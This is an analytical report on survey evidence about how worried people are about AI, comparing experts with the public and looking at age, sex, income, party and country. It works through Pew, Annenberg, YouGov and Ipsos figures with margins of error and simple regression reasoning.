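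Experts also have a stake in AI's success, which seems to influence how they see AI companies. According to Pew Research Center, 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those in private business. In the London survey, researchers in companies were also more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. But they were no less worried about jobs, which 9% of them named as their greatest worry, compared with 7% of researchers at universities. The two groups also gave similar answers about AI's impact on different parts of society.

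Karger and colleagues' results are also evidence against the idea that people who work on AI play down its costs out of self-interest. Assuming rapid progress, AI experts forecast 8% unemployment in 2050, compared with economists' 6%, and they also expected lower household incomes than economists did. Neither result rules out self-interest, though, because about half of these AI experts studied policy and did not work for AI companies, and university researchers also gain from enthusiasm about AI.

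### Knowledge and the speed of progress

Experts know more about what AI can do, and that probably explains some of their optimism about its benefits. Among Pew's experts, 51% thought AI would drive people around better than human drivers do, compared with 19% of the public. But experts were just as worried as the public about bias and false information, so knowing more about AI doesn't seem to reduce every worry.

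Knowing about AI also doesn't make someone an expert on labour markets. Economists know more about them, and they expected a larger fall in participation than the public did. The public's forecast of 60% for 2050 is less than three points below today's rate, and some of that drop would come from an ageing population. Such a small drop seems inconsistent with the 64% who told Pew there would be fewer jobs, but many of them probably don't expect a large decline. Pew asked only about the direction of the change, while Karger and colleagues asked about its size.

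Experts tend to expect AI to advance faster than the public does, so expecting slower progress probably doesn't explain why they worry less. Stanford HAI reports that in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's forecasts of AI's abilities, experts and the public agreed in 9% of cases, and where they differed, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time.

One of those forecasts was the share of American working hours in which people would use generative AI (AI that produces text or images) by 2030. The *AI Index* gives two figures for the experts, 80% in its highlights and 18% in the main text. The 80% must be a mistake, because the same chapter puts the public's forecast at 10% and the gap between the groups at 8.2 points. It also puts the experts' upper quartile at just over 30%, so three-quarters of them forecast less than that. Economists in Karger and colleagues' survey forecast 10.1%,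 or 24.2% if AI progress is rapid.

Faster progress should mean quicker job losses, so different views about speed can't easily explain why experts worry less about those losses than the public does. The public also may not always expect slower progress. In Karger and colleagues' survey, members of the public put the chance of rapid progress by 2030 at 18.1% on average, while economists put it at 14.0%. When members of the expert panel answered the same question in February 2026, they gave rapid progress a higher probability than participants in the main survey had, but their economic forecasts were similar.

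Disagreement about the pace of AI progress also explains little of why economists' forecasts differ. Karger and colleagues divided the variance in the economists' forecasts, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes spread, into its sources. For the richest tenth's share of wealth in 2050, 79% came from individual economists' own uncertainty about what would happen at a given pace of AI progress. Another 19% came from economists expecting different results from the same pace, and only 0.1% came from disagreement about the pace itself. Some of the 19% may have arisen because economists pictured different things when told to assume "rapid" progress. But the reasons they gave were mostly about economics and politics, including whether governments would tax and redistribute the gains and who would own the AI systems.

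## Which people within a country worry most?

Women tend to worry more about AI than men, and in the United States Democrats now worry more than Republicans on many questions. American adults under 30 used to be the least worried age group, but now worry about as much as older adults. Age, sex, income and politics are together only weak predictors of how worried someone is. Most published breakdowns cover unease about AI in general. The few that cover inequality or extinction suggest that the groups more worried about one aren't always more worried about the other.

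### Young adults catch up

Pew has asked Americans every year since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. The table gives the share who were more concerned than excited.

| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
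| 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |
| All adults | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |

Between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT introduced millions of people to chatbots, concern rose by 13 to 16 points in every age group. The national figure has barely moved since then, largely because a further 13-point rise among adults under 30 offset a 12-point fall among those aged 50 to 64. Pew Research Center notes that the rise among people over 30 came mainly in the first two years, but two-thirds of the increase among those aged 50 to 64 has since disappeared.

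Yearly changes within one age group are less certain than national changes because the samples are smaller. But even if only a tenth of Pew's respondents were under 30, the margin of error on the change between two years would be about 7 points. The 8-point rise since 2025 is just above that, and the 16-point rise since 2024 is far above it.

Between 2021 and 2026, five of the twelve birth years in the under-30 group aged out and five new ones came in. If the people who stayed in the group had kept their 2021 views, nearly 90% of the newcomers would have to be more concerned than excited for the group's figure to reach 55%. Many young adults must therefore have changed their minds.

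Young people have only caught up with older age groups on Pew's question, but on others they are the most negative age group. In June and July 2026, 47% of under-30s told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that AI's impact on the United States over ten years would be negative, compared with 30% of people aged 65 and over. Yet the older group was the most concerned in Pew's survey that June. Undecided respondents don't explain the contrast, because excluding them only raises the Annenberg figures to 52% and 34%.

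One possible reason is that Pew asked how AI in daily life makes people feel, while Annenberg asked for a forecast about the country. An older person may find chatbots unsettling and still think the country needs AI. In Pew's June survey, 56% of people aged 65 and over said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, compared with 26% of people under 30.

The age pattern also seems to differ between extinction and daily life. In YouGov's large poll of April 2023, younger people appeared more concerned than older people about AI ending the human race. In Pew's series on AI in daily life, under-30s were the least concerned age group that year by a wide margin.

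### Why did young adults turn against AI?

The obvious explanation for young adults' worry about AI is fear for their jobs. Pew Research Center found that the share of under-30s who expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, the largest rise of any age group. The share rose from 66% to 74% among people aged 30 to 49, and by 3 to 5 points among older groups.

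But people aged 30 to 49 are now just as gloomy about jobs as the young, and their general concern rose by only 4 points over those two years, compared with 16 among under-30s. Young workers also seem less worried about the jobs they already have. In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked people how worried they were about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. Among those who were working, about 33% of under-30s were worried (29 out of 87), compared with 48% of those aged 30 to 49 (44 out of 92). The gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

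Young people may worry less about losing a café job than about the career they hoped would follow it. In the April 2026 survey by King's College London, 62% of British university students expected AI to replace more than a quarter of entry-level jobs within three years, compared with 44% of the public. This expectation evidently doesn't have to turn people against AI, since 43% of the students thought AI was positive for humanity, compared with only 24% of the public.

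Young Americans also expect AI to do harm beyond jobs. In the summer Annenberg survey, 67% of under-30s thought AI would be bad for the environment, compared with 35% of people aged 65 and over. That 32-point gap is much wider than the 19-point gap on jobs (69% against 50%). Older people were more often unsure about the environment, but the environmental gap is still wider when unsure respondents are excluded, at about 25 points against 16. On education and skills, 51% of the youngest group and 29% of the oldest expected a negative impact. Pew Research Center also found that under-30s are as likely to think chatbots hurt their own creativity as help it, so some of their unease probably comes from using AI and disliking the results.

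In Annenberg's summer survey, though, the heaviest AI users were less pessimistic than non-users. Among the heaviest users, 29% expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 54% of people who hadn't used it in the past month. Most young adults use AI, but only 37% of under-30s in that survey had used it many times or almost every day in the past month, compared with 46% of people aged 30 to 49.

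*Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) surveyed 2,002 British adults in December 2025 about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Respondents rated them from 0 (more harms than benefits) to 100 (more benefits than harms), and the average was 56.7. People who used chatbots at least weekly scored 18.9 points higher than others of the same age, sex, education and politics. Older people were also more positive than younger people with the same chatbot use, sex, education and politics, by 1.65 points per decade of age.

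So a 25-year-old would score about 6.6 points lower than a 65-year-old with the same habits. But if the younger person used chatbots every week and the older one didn't, the younger would score about

$$18.9-4\times1.65=12.3$$

points higher. A simple comparison of age groups mixes the two effects, which may be one reason why British students look cheerful and young Americans don't.

Young Americans were also more hopeful than older people about AI's effect on the economy in a YouGov poll, but not in a later Annenberg survey. In September 2025, 26% of under-30s told YouGov that the effect would be mostly positive, compared with 12% of older people. In Annenberg's survey a few months later, 16% of under-30s and 21% of people over 50 expected a positive effect. Young people may have become less hopeful between the two surveys, but the difference could also come from YouGov's use of an opt-in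 panel, since careless answers from young volunteers have misled pollsters before.

### Women and men

British women are clearly more negative about AI than British men. The table shows the results from King's College London's survey of 2,000 people.

| Statement | Women agree | Women disagree | Men agree | Men disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is positive for humanity | 18% | 44% | 30% | 35% |
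| AI is positive for the UK | 23% | 34% | 33% | 29% |
| AI will improve my life | 22% | 41% | 32% | 34% |

Men aren't enthusiastic either, and more of them disagreed than agreed with two of the three statements. Among university students, who are more positive overall, 52% of men and just under 40% of women thought AI was positive for humanity.

The difference remains when men and women have the same habits. Enock and Margetts found that men scored 7.35 points higher on the harms-and-benefits scale than other respondents with the same age, education, politics and level of use. Men's odds of being worried about the risks of chatbots were 0.71 times those of other respondents. With 70% of the sample worried, those odds correspond to about 66% of men and 73% of women.

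The sample overstates how many Britons use and like chatbots. Enock and Margetts recruited people through Prolific, a website where volunteers sign up for studies, and 93% of them had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in an Ipsos study for the BBC. The gap between men and women is probably more reliable than the figure for overall enthusiasm, because the same bias affects both sexes.

Enock and Margetts suggest that women see more risk online because they more often experience harms such as harassment. This may be part of the reason, but women also worry more for other people. Among parents of children under 30 in the King's survey, 56% of mothers and 43% of fathers were worried about AI's effect on their child's career. Only 9% of mothers were excited about it, compared with 22% of fathers. Mothers and fathers have sons and daughters in much the same proportions, so differences in what their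 children face can't explain the gap.

None of these questions is specifically about inequality or catastrophe. *What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M. for the website Clearer Thinking, surveyed 403 Americans in October 2025 about how concerned they were about each of sixteen possible problems. Women were slightly more worried than men about inequality and autonomous weapons, with a correlation of 0.17 for each. Any difference on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was below the study's threshold of 0.15, so men and women may still differ slightly on loss of control.

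Americans' views of AI differ more by sex and age together than by either alone. In an NBC News poll from March 2026, republished by The Greek Courier (2026), women aged 18 to 49 gave AI a net rating of −41 (the share with a positive view minus the share with a negative one), while men over 50 gave it +2. Voters aged 18 to 34 of both sexes gave it −44.

### Income and education

Workers who earn more are more likely to expect AI to improve their jobs. In the June 2026 Ipsos poll for Groundwork Collaborative, four in ten workers earning at least $100,000 expected this, compared with 19% of those earning under $50,000, according to Semafor. If both groups are right, AI will improve the jobs of a larger share of high earners than low earners. Groundwork's Alex Jacquez called it "yet another class divide".

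The other 81% do not necessarily expect harm. Many low earners may see little use for AI in cleaning, driving or caring for people. In the poll, white-collar workers also used AI more than blue-collar workers, and Black workers were more likely than white workers to expect AI to replace their job.

Better-off people also like AI more in general. In an April 2026 Fox News poll, 54% of voters in households with an income of at least $100,000 had a favourable view of AI, while 54% of all voters had an unfavourable one. Among women without a college degree, 60% had an unfavourable view.

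Education has a less straightforward effect, because graduates tend to be both more hopeful and more worried about their own work. King's College London compared 740 British graduate workers with 457 non-graduates.

| Answer from British workers | Graduates | Non-graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Excited that AI could make their job easier or more interesting | 41% | 28% |
| Worried about AI replacing their job | 45% | 34% |
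| Would gain none of six listed benefits if AI took over routine tasks | 17% | 35% |

Graduates more often do the kind of office work that AI can already help with, so they have more to gain and more to lose. Non-graduates are more likely to think that AI will have little effect on them. King's counted people with some higher education below degree level as graduates. Enock and Margetts found no link between education and attitudes in Britain once they accounted for AI use, age, sex and politics, perhaps because graduates' greater hopes and fears cancel out.

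Graduates are also more likely to expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries. In Pew Research Center's June survey, 62% of Americans with a bachelor's degree expected this, compared with 46% of those without one. American graduates are unlikely to lose out if that happens. Expecting AI to increase inequality is therefore different from expecting to be harmed by it, and the people who expect more inequality may be those least at risk themselves.

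Income and education are hard to separate in these polls. Graduates earn more and are more likely to vote Democratic, which could explain part of the 16-point gap between graduates and non-graduates on rich and poor countries. A fair test of education's effect would compare graduates and non-graduates with the same income and politics.

### Where the parties divide

Republicans used to worry more about AI than Democrats did. In 2021 and 2023 they were about 15 points more likely to tell Pew that they were more concerned than excited about it, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). By 2025 the two parties were nearly level, at 50% and 51%.

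Liberals have become much more likely than conservatives to worry that AI could end humanity. In 2023 the two groups were about equally worried, at 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives. By the second half of 2026, according to YouGov, the share had risen to 61% among liberals and was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44%. If a poll includes about 300 people from each group, the margin of error on the gap between them is around 8 points, so a 17-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

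Other polls seem to show that AI is hardly a partisan issue. In July 2026, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 85% of Democrats, 84% of Republicans and 87% of independents thought AI was at least somewhat risky for society, and called AI "a relatively nonpartisan issue". The table includes this result and eight others.

| What respondents said | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
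|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is at least somewhat risky for society | Wisconsin, July 2026 | 85% | 84% | 1 |
| More concerned than excited about AI | Pew, June 2025 | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| AI will have a negative impact on the US | Annenberg, June–July 2026 | 41% | 36% | 5 |
| Concerned that a technology will end the human race | YouGov, early 2026 | 46% | 37% | 9 |
| AI is advancing too quickly | YouGov, July 2026 | 68% | 56% | 12 |
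| AI will widen the gap between rich and poor countries | Pew, June 2026 | 60% | 45% | 15 |
| AI will have a negative impact on jobs | Annenberg, June–July 2026 | 66% | 50% | 16 |
| AI will have a negative impact on the environment | Annenberg, June–July 2026 | 58% | 37% | 21 |
| AI's risks are "very serious" | YouGov, September 2026 | 53% | 29% | 24 |

Democrats and Republicans seem to agree that AI is risky but disagree about how serious the risk is, so the first and last rows can both be right. When nearly everyone in both parties says AI carries some risk, the parties can't differ by much. They can differ much more on a question that counts only the strongest answer. In the September poll, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 45% of independents also called the risks very serious.

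The gap between the parties also depends on the subject of the question. They differ by 15 points or more on jobs, the environment and inequality between countries, where they disagreed long before AI. On AI's overall impact on the country, where respondents could have almost anything in mind, the gap is 5 points and could be due to chance. Travis M.'s study found a similar pattern. More conservative people worried less about inequality (a correlation of −0.22) and about bias and discrimination (−0.16), but politics had no notable link with any of the other fourteen problems, including superintelligence.

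Americans may largely be applying their existing views on inequality to AI. Someone who thinks politicians exaggerate inequality in general will probably think the same about inequality from AI. That explanation doesn't work for extinction, because in 2023 the two camps were almost equally concerned about it.

The change of president is a better explanation for the shift on extinction. Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and has promoted AI as a race that the United States must win. In Pew's June survey, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats called American leadership in AI extremely or very important. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows that Democrats have also become more sceptical than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI. If people worry more about a powerful technology when the other party is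 in charge of it, conservatives should become more worried again under a Democratic president. The timing so far fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. The parties had drawn level on Pew's question within months of Trump's return, so some of the movement may have started earlier.

Opinion of AI companies may also be dividing along party lines. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Republicans and Democrats viewed them similarly in 2024, but Democrats now have "almost no favorable view" of them. That seems exaggerated, because in the Axios Harris poll the article is based on, 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, compared with 44% of Republicans.

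Democrats worry more than Republicans even about their own jobs. In Annenberg's spring survey, 35% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans were worried about losing their job or hours to AI. Among those who were working, the gap was slightly wider, at 48% against 30%. Democrats may do more of the office work that AI could take over, but what people hear from their party about the economy may also partly shape how they judge their own prospects.

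Independents were more negative about AI than Democrats or Republicans in Annenberg's summer survey, where 46% of them expected it to have a negative impact on the country, though only 157 independents took part. In the Fox News poll, 64% of independents had an unfavourable view of AI, compared with 61% of Democrats. Many voters favour neither party on the issue. In the NBC News poll, 33% of voters said that neither party was good at dealing with AI, and 24% said that the two were about the same.

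Politics matters less in Britain. Enock and Margetts asked people to place themselves on a scale from 0 (extremely left) to 100 (extremely right). Their scores on harms and benefits rose by 1.07 points with each 10-point step to the right. Someone at 70 would be about 4 points more positive than someone at 30, a much smaller gap than the one between men and women.

### How little these traits explain

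Travis M. combined each person's sixteen answers into an average concern score from 0 to 4, then tested how well twelve traits could predict it. The traits included age, sex, education, income, class, religion, knowledge of AI and three measures of political views. Together they accounted for 8% of the variance in these scores. In symbols,

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum(y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum(y_i-\bar{y})^2}=0.08,$$

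where $y_i$ is a person's actual score, $\hat{y}_i$ is the score that their traits predict and $\bar{y}$ is the average for everyone. If you guessed the average for every person, you would make errors of a certain size. Using all twelve traits would make the squared errors 8% smaller, and the typical error only about 4% smaller, because $\sqrt{0.92}\approx0.96$.

Even 8% is probably too high, because twelve traits with no connection to concern would still account for about 3% of the variance among 403 people by chance (12 divided by 402). After the standard correction, about 5% remains. Only gender and spirituality had effects that were both statistically significant and large enough to matter, with women and people who described themselves as spiritual slightly more concerned.

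The study could have missed real differences. Its participants were volunteers from Positly, a recruitment platform run by the same organisation, and few of them knew very little or a great deal about AI. With 403 people, the margin of error on a correlation is about 0.10, so weak links are easy to miss. The three political measures also overlap, which makes it hard to separate their contributions in a regression.

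Concern about inequality and concern about superintelligence went with different traits. Women were more worried about inequality and conservatives less, while spiritual people were more worried about superintelligence, with a correlation of 0.20. These links are weak, and conservatism accounts for only about 5% of the variation in concern about inequality. Averaging all sixteen problems mostly hides the difference between conservatives and others, because conservatives were no different on most subjects besides inequality.

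Age may matter more than the study suggests. A simple regression tests for a steady rise or fall with age, so it would miss most of the pattern in Pew's 2026 figures, where concern is highest among the oldest and youngest adults and lowest among those aged 50 to 64. The study dates from October 2025, and its conclusion that concern about AI "has not been politicized" is harder to defend after the YouGov polls of 2026.

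Yet those polls don't contradict the finding that traits explain little, because a large gap between groups can go with a wide spread of opinion inside each one. Take YouGov's 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives who were concerned about AI ending humanity, and suppose that the two camps are equally large. The overall share is 52.5%, and each camp lies 8.5 points away from it. Ideology then accounts for

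$$\frac{0.085^2}{0.525\times0.475}\approx0.03,$$

or 3%, of the variance in their answers. Someone who guessed that every liberal was concerned and every conservative wasn't would be right 58.5% of the time. Guessing that everyone was concerned would be right 52.5% of the time.

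## How does worry differ between countries?

People in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia are among the most negative about AI, and people in China and much of Southeast Asia are among the most enthusiastic. Most large international surveys measured general feelings such as nervousness, excitement or trust, and very few covered catastrophe or inequality.

### Hope varies more than nervousness

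The research firm Ipsos has run the AI Monitor, an international survey, every year since 2022. Respondents say whether they agree that products and services using AI make them excited and, separately, whether they agree that such products make them nervous. The 2025 wave covered 23,216 adults in 30 countries between March 21 and April 4, according to Stanford HAI. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* reports that an average of 52% were excited and 53% were nervous that year. Ipsos (2026) gives regional averages for the 2026 wave.

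| Region, 2026 | Excited | Nervous | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific | 64% | 52% | +12 |
| Latin America | 56% | 47% | +9 |
| Europe | 39% | 50% | −11 |
| North America | 29% | 65% | −36 |

North Americans stand out on both nervousness and excitement about AI, but the other three regions differ by only 5 points on nervousness and by 25 on excitement. Europeans were slightly less likely than people in the Asia-Pacific region to say that AI makes them nervous. They differ mainly in being less excited about it, much as the American public differs from AI scientists mainly in how it sees AI's benefits.

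Regional averages hide large differences between countries, such as those between Australia and Indonesia in the Asia-Pacific region. In 2025, respondents in China and Indonesia were the most excited about AI, and fewer than half of them were nervous about it. Stanford HAI also reports that more than 80% of people in China, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore expected AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years.

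Indians seem to have become more ambivalent about AI. Nervousness rose by 14 points between 2024 and 2025, the sharpest rise in any country, while excitement rose by 2 points. That left 66% nervous and 65% excited, according to Apeejay News. Even if Ipsos had surveyed only 500 Indians each year, the margin of error on the change would be about 6 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the rise in nervousness.

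The research firm Public First found a similar divide in 2026, when it polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries about whether AI would make society better or worse. GZERO Media (2026) reports that the United States and Canada were the most negative on balance, followed by France, Britain and Germany. Nigeria was the most positive, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil.

### Young people in English-speaking countries

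*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) compares 25 countries on whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited, a question Pew Research Center asks Americans every year. Pew surveyed 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April 2025, and 5,023 Americans in June. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited, 16% were more excited than concerned and 42% felt both equally. The share who were more excited than concerned was no higher than three in ten in any country.

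The table covers twelve of the countries. The last column gives the share who had at least some trust in their own country to regulate AI effectively. A dash means Pew found no statistically significant difference between young and old.

| Country | More concerned than excited | Aged 18–34 | Aged 50 and over | Trust own country to regulate AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 47% | 54% | 44% |
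| Italy | 50% | 34% | 58% | 37% |
| Australia | 49% | 42% | 57% | 65% |
| Brazil | 48% | 32% | 60% | 36% |
| Greece | 47% | 18% | 59% | 22% |
| Canada | 45% | 36% | 51% | 64% |
| Britain | 39% | 31% | 46% | 57% |
| Germany | 29% | 20% | 35% | 70% |
| Japan | 28% | 14% | 38% | 41% |
| Nigeria | 24% | – | – | 46% |
| India | 19% | – | – | 89% |
| South Korea | 16% | – | – | 55% |

Among people aged 50 and over, Brazilians, Greeks and Italians were all more concerned about AI than Americans. Among people under 35 in the 19 countries where age made a clear difference, Americans, Australians and Canadians were the most concerned, and Greeks were among the least. The common remark that English-speaking countries are gloomier about AI is therefore mostly true of their young people. Young Americans are also nearly as worried as old ones, so the higher average age of Americans can't explain why they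 worry more than Indians or Nigerians.

YouGov found a similar pattern in August 2025, when it surveyed nine Western countries about work. In the four English-speaking countries, 40% to 49% of people aged 18 to 29 were worried about AI's impact on their future career, compared with 23% to 38% in Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain.

The divide is less sharp among adults in general. English, Posthofen and colleagues analysed YouGov surveys from late 2025 and calculated net scores (positive minus negative) for AI's effect on society. Britain and the United States both scored −23, but France (−13) was more negative than Australia (−10), and Canada was close to neutral at −2. Spain was the most positive at +20.

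In a later survey by the polling company Mandate, 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons said AI was already harming society, compared with 35% in seven continental European countries. Social Europe points out that many Europeans are undecided. In Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary, 41% to 45% gave a neutral answer or didn't know.

Social Europe suggests that Europeans are calmer because Europe isn't leading the race to build the most powerful AI, has seen less conflict over data centres and hasn't yet had a wave of job losses attributed to AI. The explanation about data centres is plausible, since 63% of Americans said a data centre next door would be bad news, about two to three times the share in the European countries. The explanation about leading the race is weaker, because China is one of the leaders in AI and its people are among the most excited about it. Everyday use of AI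 doesn't explain the differences well either. English and colleagues found that 37% of both Americans and Canadians use AI at least weekly in their personal lives, yet their net scores are 21 points apart.

### How much of the difference is real?

Italians tie with Americans as the most concerned public in Pew's survey, but they look fairly relaxed in YouGov's, where they gave AI's effect on society a net score of +3. Brazil is also among the most concerned countries in Pew's survey, but it is among the most hopeful in Public First's.

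The surveys differ in their questions and dates, and their samples probably matter too. Pew telephoned Italians and interviewed Brazilians face to face. YouGov uses an online panel, which tends to miss people who seldom use the internet, and those people worry more in many countries. In Greece, 52% of people who were online several times a day or less were more concerned than excited, compared with 20% of those online almost constantly.

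This problem is worse in poorer countries, where people who join online panels are often younger, more urban and more educated than the general population. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG used such panels to survey 48,340 people in 47 countries. The survey ran from November 2024 to mid-January 2025 (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*). Overall, 46% of respondents were willing to trust AI systems (The New Times). In Australia, only 36% were, and 78% were concerned about negative outcomes (HRD, *Australia lags in trust despite AI growing use*). People in emerging economies were more trusting and more optimistic than people in advanced ones (BusinessWorld, *Emerging economies lead the way in AI trust, survey shows*).

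Stanford HAI warns that the Nigerian respondents in particular were disproportionately urban and highly educated, and adds that the differences between countries remained when the Melbourne team controlled for age and education. This partly addresses the problem, since it means that educated young Nigerians are more positive than educated young Australians. But the survey can't show what a Nigerian farmer without internet access thinks, because the panel has few or no such people.

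Pew's face-to-face interviews are better evidence on that. They still found low levels of concern in India (19%), Nigeria (24%) and Kenya (31%), so online sampling can't be the whole reason why poorer countries seem less worried. But fewer than half of Indians had heard or read even a little about AI. In the full results published by Pew Research Center (2025), 26% of Indians gave no answer to the question about concern and excitement, compared with 1% of Americans. Leaving these people out raises India's figure to

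$$\frac{19}{100-26}\approx0.26,$$

or 26%, which narrows the gap with the United States from 31 points to about 25. Someone who has barely heard of AI and isn't worried about it is also in a very different position from someone who has thought about it and feels reassured.

The presence of an interviewer could also affect how much worry people report. Most of Pew's American respondents and its Australian panel answered online, while people in the other 23 countries spoke to an interviewer. The United States and Australia are among the three most concerned countries, perhaps partly because people admit to more worry in private. But Italians were just as concerned on the telephone, so the survey method can't explain all of the difference between countries.

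Ipsos' statements raise a different problem, which is that people in some cultures agree more readily with whatever an interviewer or questionnaire puts to them. Suppose that $e$ is the share of a country's people who are really excited, $n$ is the share who are really nervous, and the habit of agreeing adds the same amount $a$ to both. The survey then records $e+a$ and $n+a$, and subtracting one from the other removes the habit:

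$$(e+a)-(n+a)=e-n$$

The difference between the two shares, in the last column of the regional table, is positive in Asia-Pacific and Latin America and negative in Europe and North America, so a general habit of agreeing with statements can't explain the regional order. That habit could still inflate the individual shares. They add up to 116% in Asia-Pacific and 89% in Europe, although people with mixed feelings would also agree with both statements.

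Subtraction doesn't correct for differences in translation. In English, "nervous" can mean anything from mild unease to dread, and its nearest equivalents in other languages differ in meaning (the French *nerveux* can also mean irritable). If one country's questionnaire uses a stronger word than another's, fewer people will agree with it, even if people in both countries feel the same. A gap of a few points between countries with different languages therefore means little, but a gap as wide as the one between North America and Asia means more.

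### Catastrophe and inequality

YouGov asked about extinction in its nine-country survey, again letting people choose up to three likely causes from a list. In each country, between 9% and 16% chose "robots / artificial intelligence", while 53% to 65% chose nuclear war. English and colleagues give the averages as 61% for nuclear war, 40% for climate change, 30% for a pandemic, 14% for the bees dying out and 13% for AI.

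The nine-country study concludes that people seem unlikely to consider AI an existential threat, which is more than its survey question can show. Someone who thinks AI could well destroy humanity, but rates nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic as more likely, wouldn't have chosen AI. All nine countries are also rich and Western, so the result can't show whether countries that are enthusiastic about AI, such as Indonesia, fear extinction less than the United States does.

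Public First's poll covered more of the world. Just over a third of its respondents ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration, energy security and rivalries between major powers. Many people described AI "taking control" as a major source of anxiety, and GZERO Media lists loss of human control among the most common fears, along with job losses and misuse. People in more than one country fear losing control, but the published accounts don't show how that fear varies between countries.

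A third is a surprisingly high share for an issue that only 6% of American voters put in their top two, but people who choose several concerns for the next five years can include AI without dropping prices or health care. In Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026), adults in 107 countries most often named problems with the economy, work, governance and safety as their country's most pressing. As in the United States, people around the world seem to worry about AI when a pollster raises it, but put other problems first when they choose for themselves.

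There is even less to compare on inequality. Apart from the 37-country survey that Lippert described, the international polls covered jobs instead. In YouGov's nine countries, between 45% and 66% of people expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates, with Britain and Australia the most pessimistic. Opinion was more evenly divided in the 2025 AI Monitor, where 31% thought AI would improve their country's job market and 35% thought it would make it worse (Ipsos, 2025). For their own jobs, 38% expected an improvement and 16% expected them to get worse, so Americans aren't alone in being more optimistic about their own prospects than about other people's.

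### Trust in government to regulate AI

Across the countries in the 2025 AI Monitor, an average of 54% of respondents trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. Stanford HAI reports that the share was 81% in Singapore, 76% in Indonesia and 31% in the United States, the lowest of any country surveyed.

Pew's results suggest that the American figure depends on the question. Pew asked whether people trust their country to regulate AI effectively, while Ipsos asked whether they trust their government to regulate it responsibly. In Pew's survey, 44% of Americans had at least some trust, more than in Japan (41%), Italy (37%), Brazil (36%) or Argentina (33%). All four countries ranked above the United States in Ipsos' survey. Some Americans who distrust their government may still trust courts, states or other institutions. India also scored higher in Pew's survey, at 89% compared with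 65% in Ipsos', while the typical country scored about the same in both.

In most countries, people who support the governing party are more likely to trust their country to regulate AI. A few months after Donald Trump returned to office, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to do so. This trust could therefore change after an election even if a country's laws and regulators stayed the same.

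### Trust, growth or jobs?

People tend to worry less about AI in countries where more people trust their country to regulate it, but the link is loose. Across Pew's 25 countries, the correlation between the share who trust their country to regulate AI and the share who are more concerned than excited is −0.51, so trust accounts for about a quarter of the variation in concern. Much of that correlation depends on two extreme cases, India, where trust is high, and Greece, where it is low. Without them it weakens to −0.35. Trust and concern are both high in Canada and Australia, and both are low in Japan and Nigeria.

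Trust and enthusiasm also go together within countries. In 19 of them, people who were more excited than concerned about AI were more likely to trust their own country to regulate it. In Greece, 51% of mainly excited people did so, compared with 16% of mainly concerned people. Poushter and colleagues found that excited people also tended to have more trust in the European Union, the United States and China. In Brazil, for example, 58% of mainly excited people trusted the United States to regulate AI, compared with 30% of mainly concerned people. Brazilians are unlikely to be relying on American regulators to protect them, so a generally trusting or hopeful outlook may explain both answers, rather than confidence in regulators making people less worried.

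Expectations about the economy fit the pattern more closely. Ipsos found that the countries most excited about AI, such as Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia, tend to be those that most expect it to help their economies. As a rough check using the YouGov surveys, the correlation between AI's perceived effect on society and its expected effect on economic growth is 0.89 across the eleven countries for which English and colleagues report both net scores. But the two scores measure nearly the same opinion. Someone who likes AI will tend to expect good things from it in every area, so the high correlation does little to explain why people like it.

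Opinions about AI's effect on jobs, a more specific question, mostly follow the same pattern. In YouGov's survey, the net score for AI's impact so far on job security was −56 in Britain, +6 in Italy and +10 in Spain. Stanford HAI reports that more than 60% of people in six non-Western countries (Nigeria, India, South Korea, Japan, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates) expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminates, while 67% of Americans and 68% of Canadians expected it to eliminate jobs. These figures deserve some caution because the chart beside them in Stanford HAI's report shows a different question. They seem to come from an online poll that Ipsos conducted for Google in autumn 2025, covering roughly 21,000 adults in 21 countries (Ipsos, 2026). Google sells AI, but that wouldn't explain why Nigerians and Canadians answered so differently.

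The main evidence that economic growth explains differences in worry is the contrast between emerging and advanced economies. People whose incomes rose as new technology arrived have some reason to welcome more of it. None of these surveys tested this explanation directly, and Germany and Japan don't fit it. Both economies have grown slowly for years, yet their people were less concerned than people in the typical country Pew surveyed.

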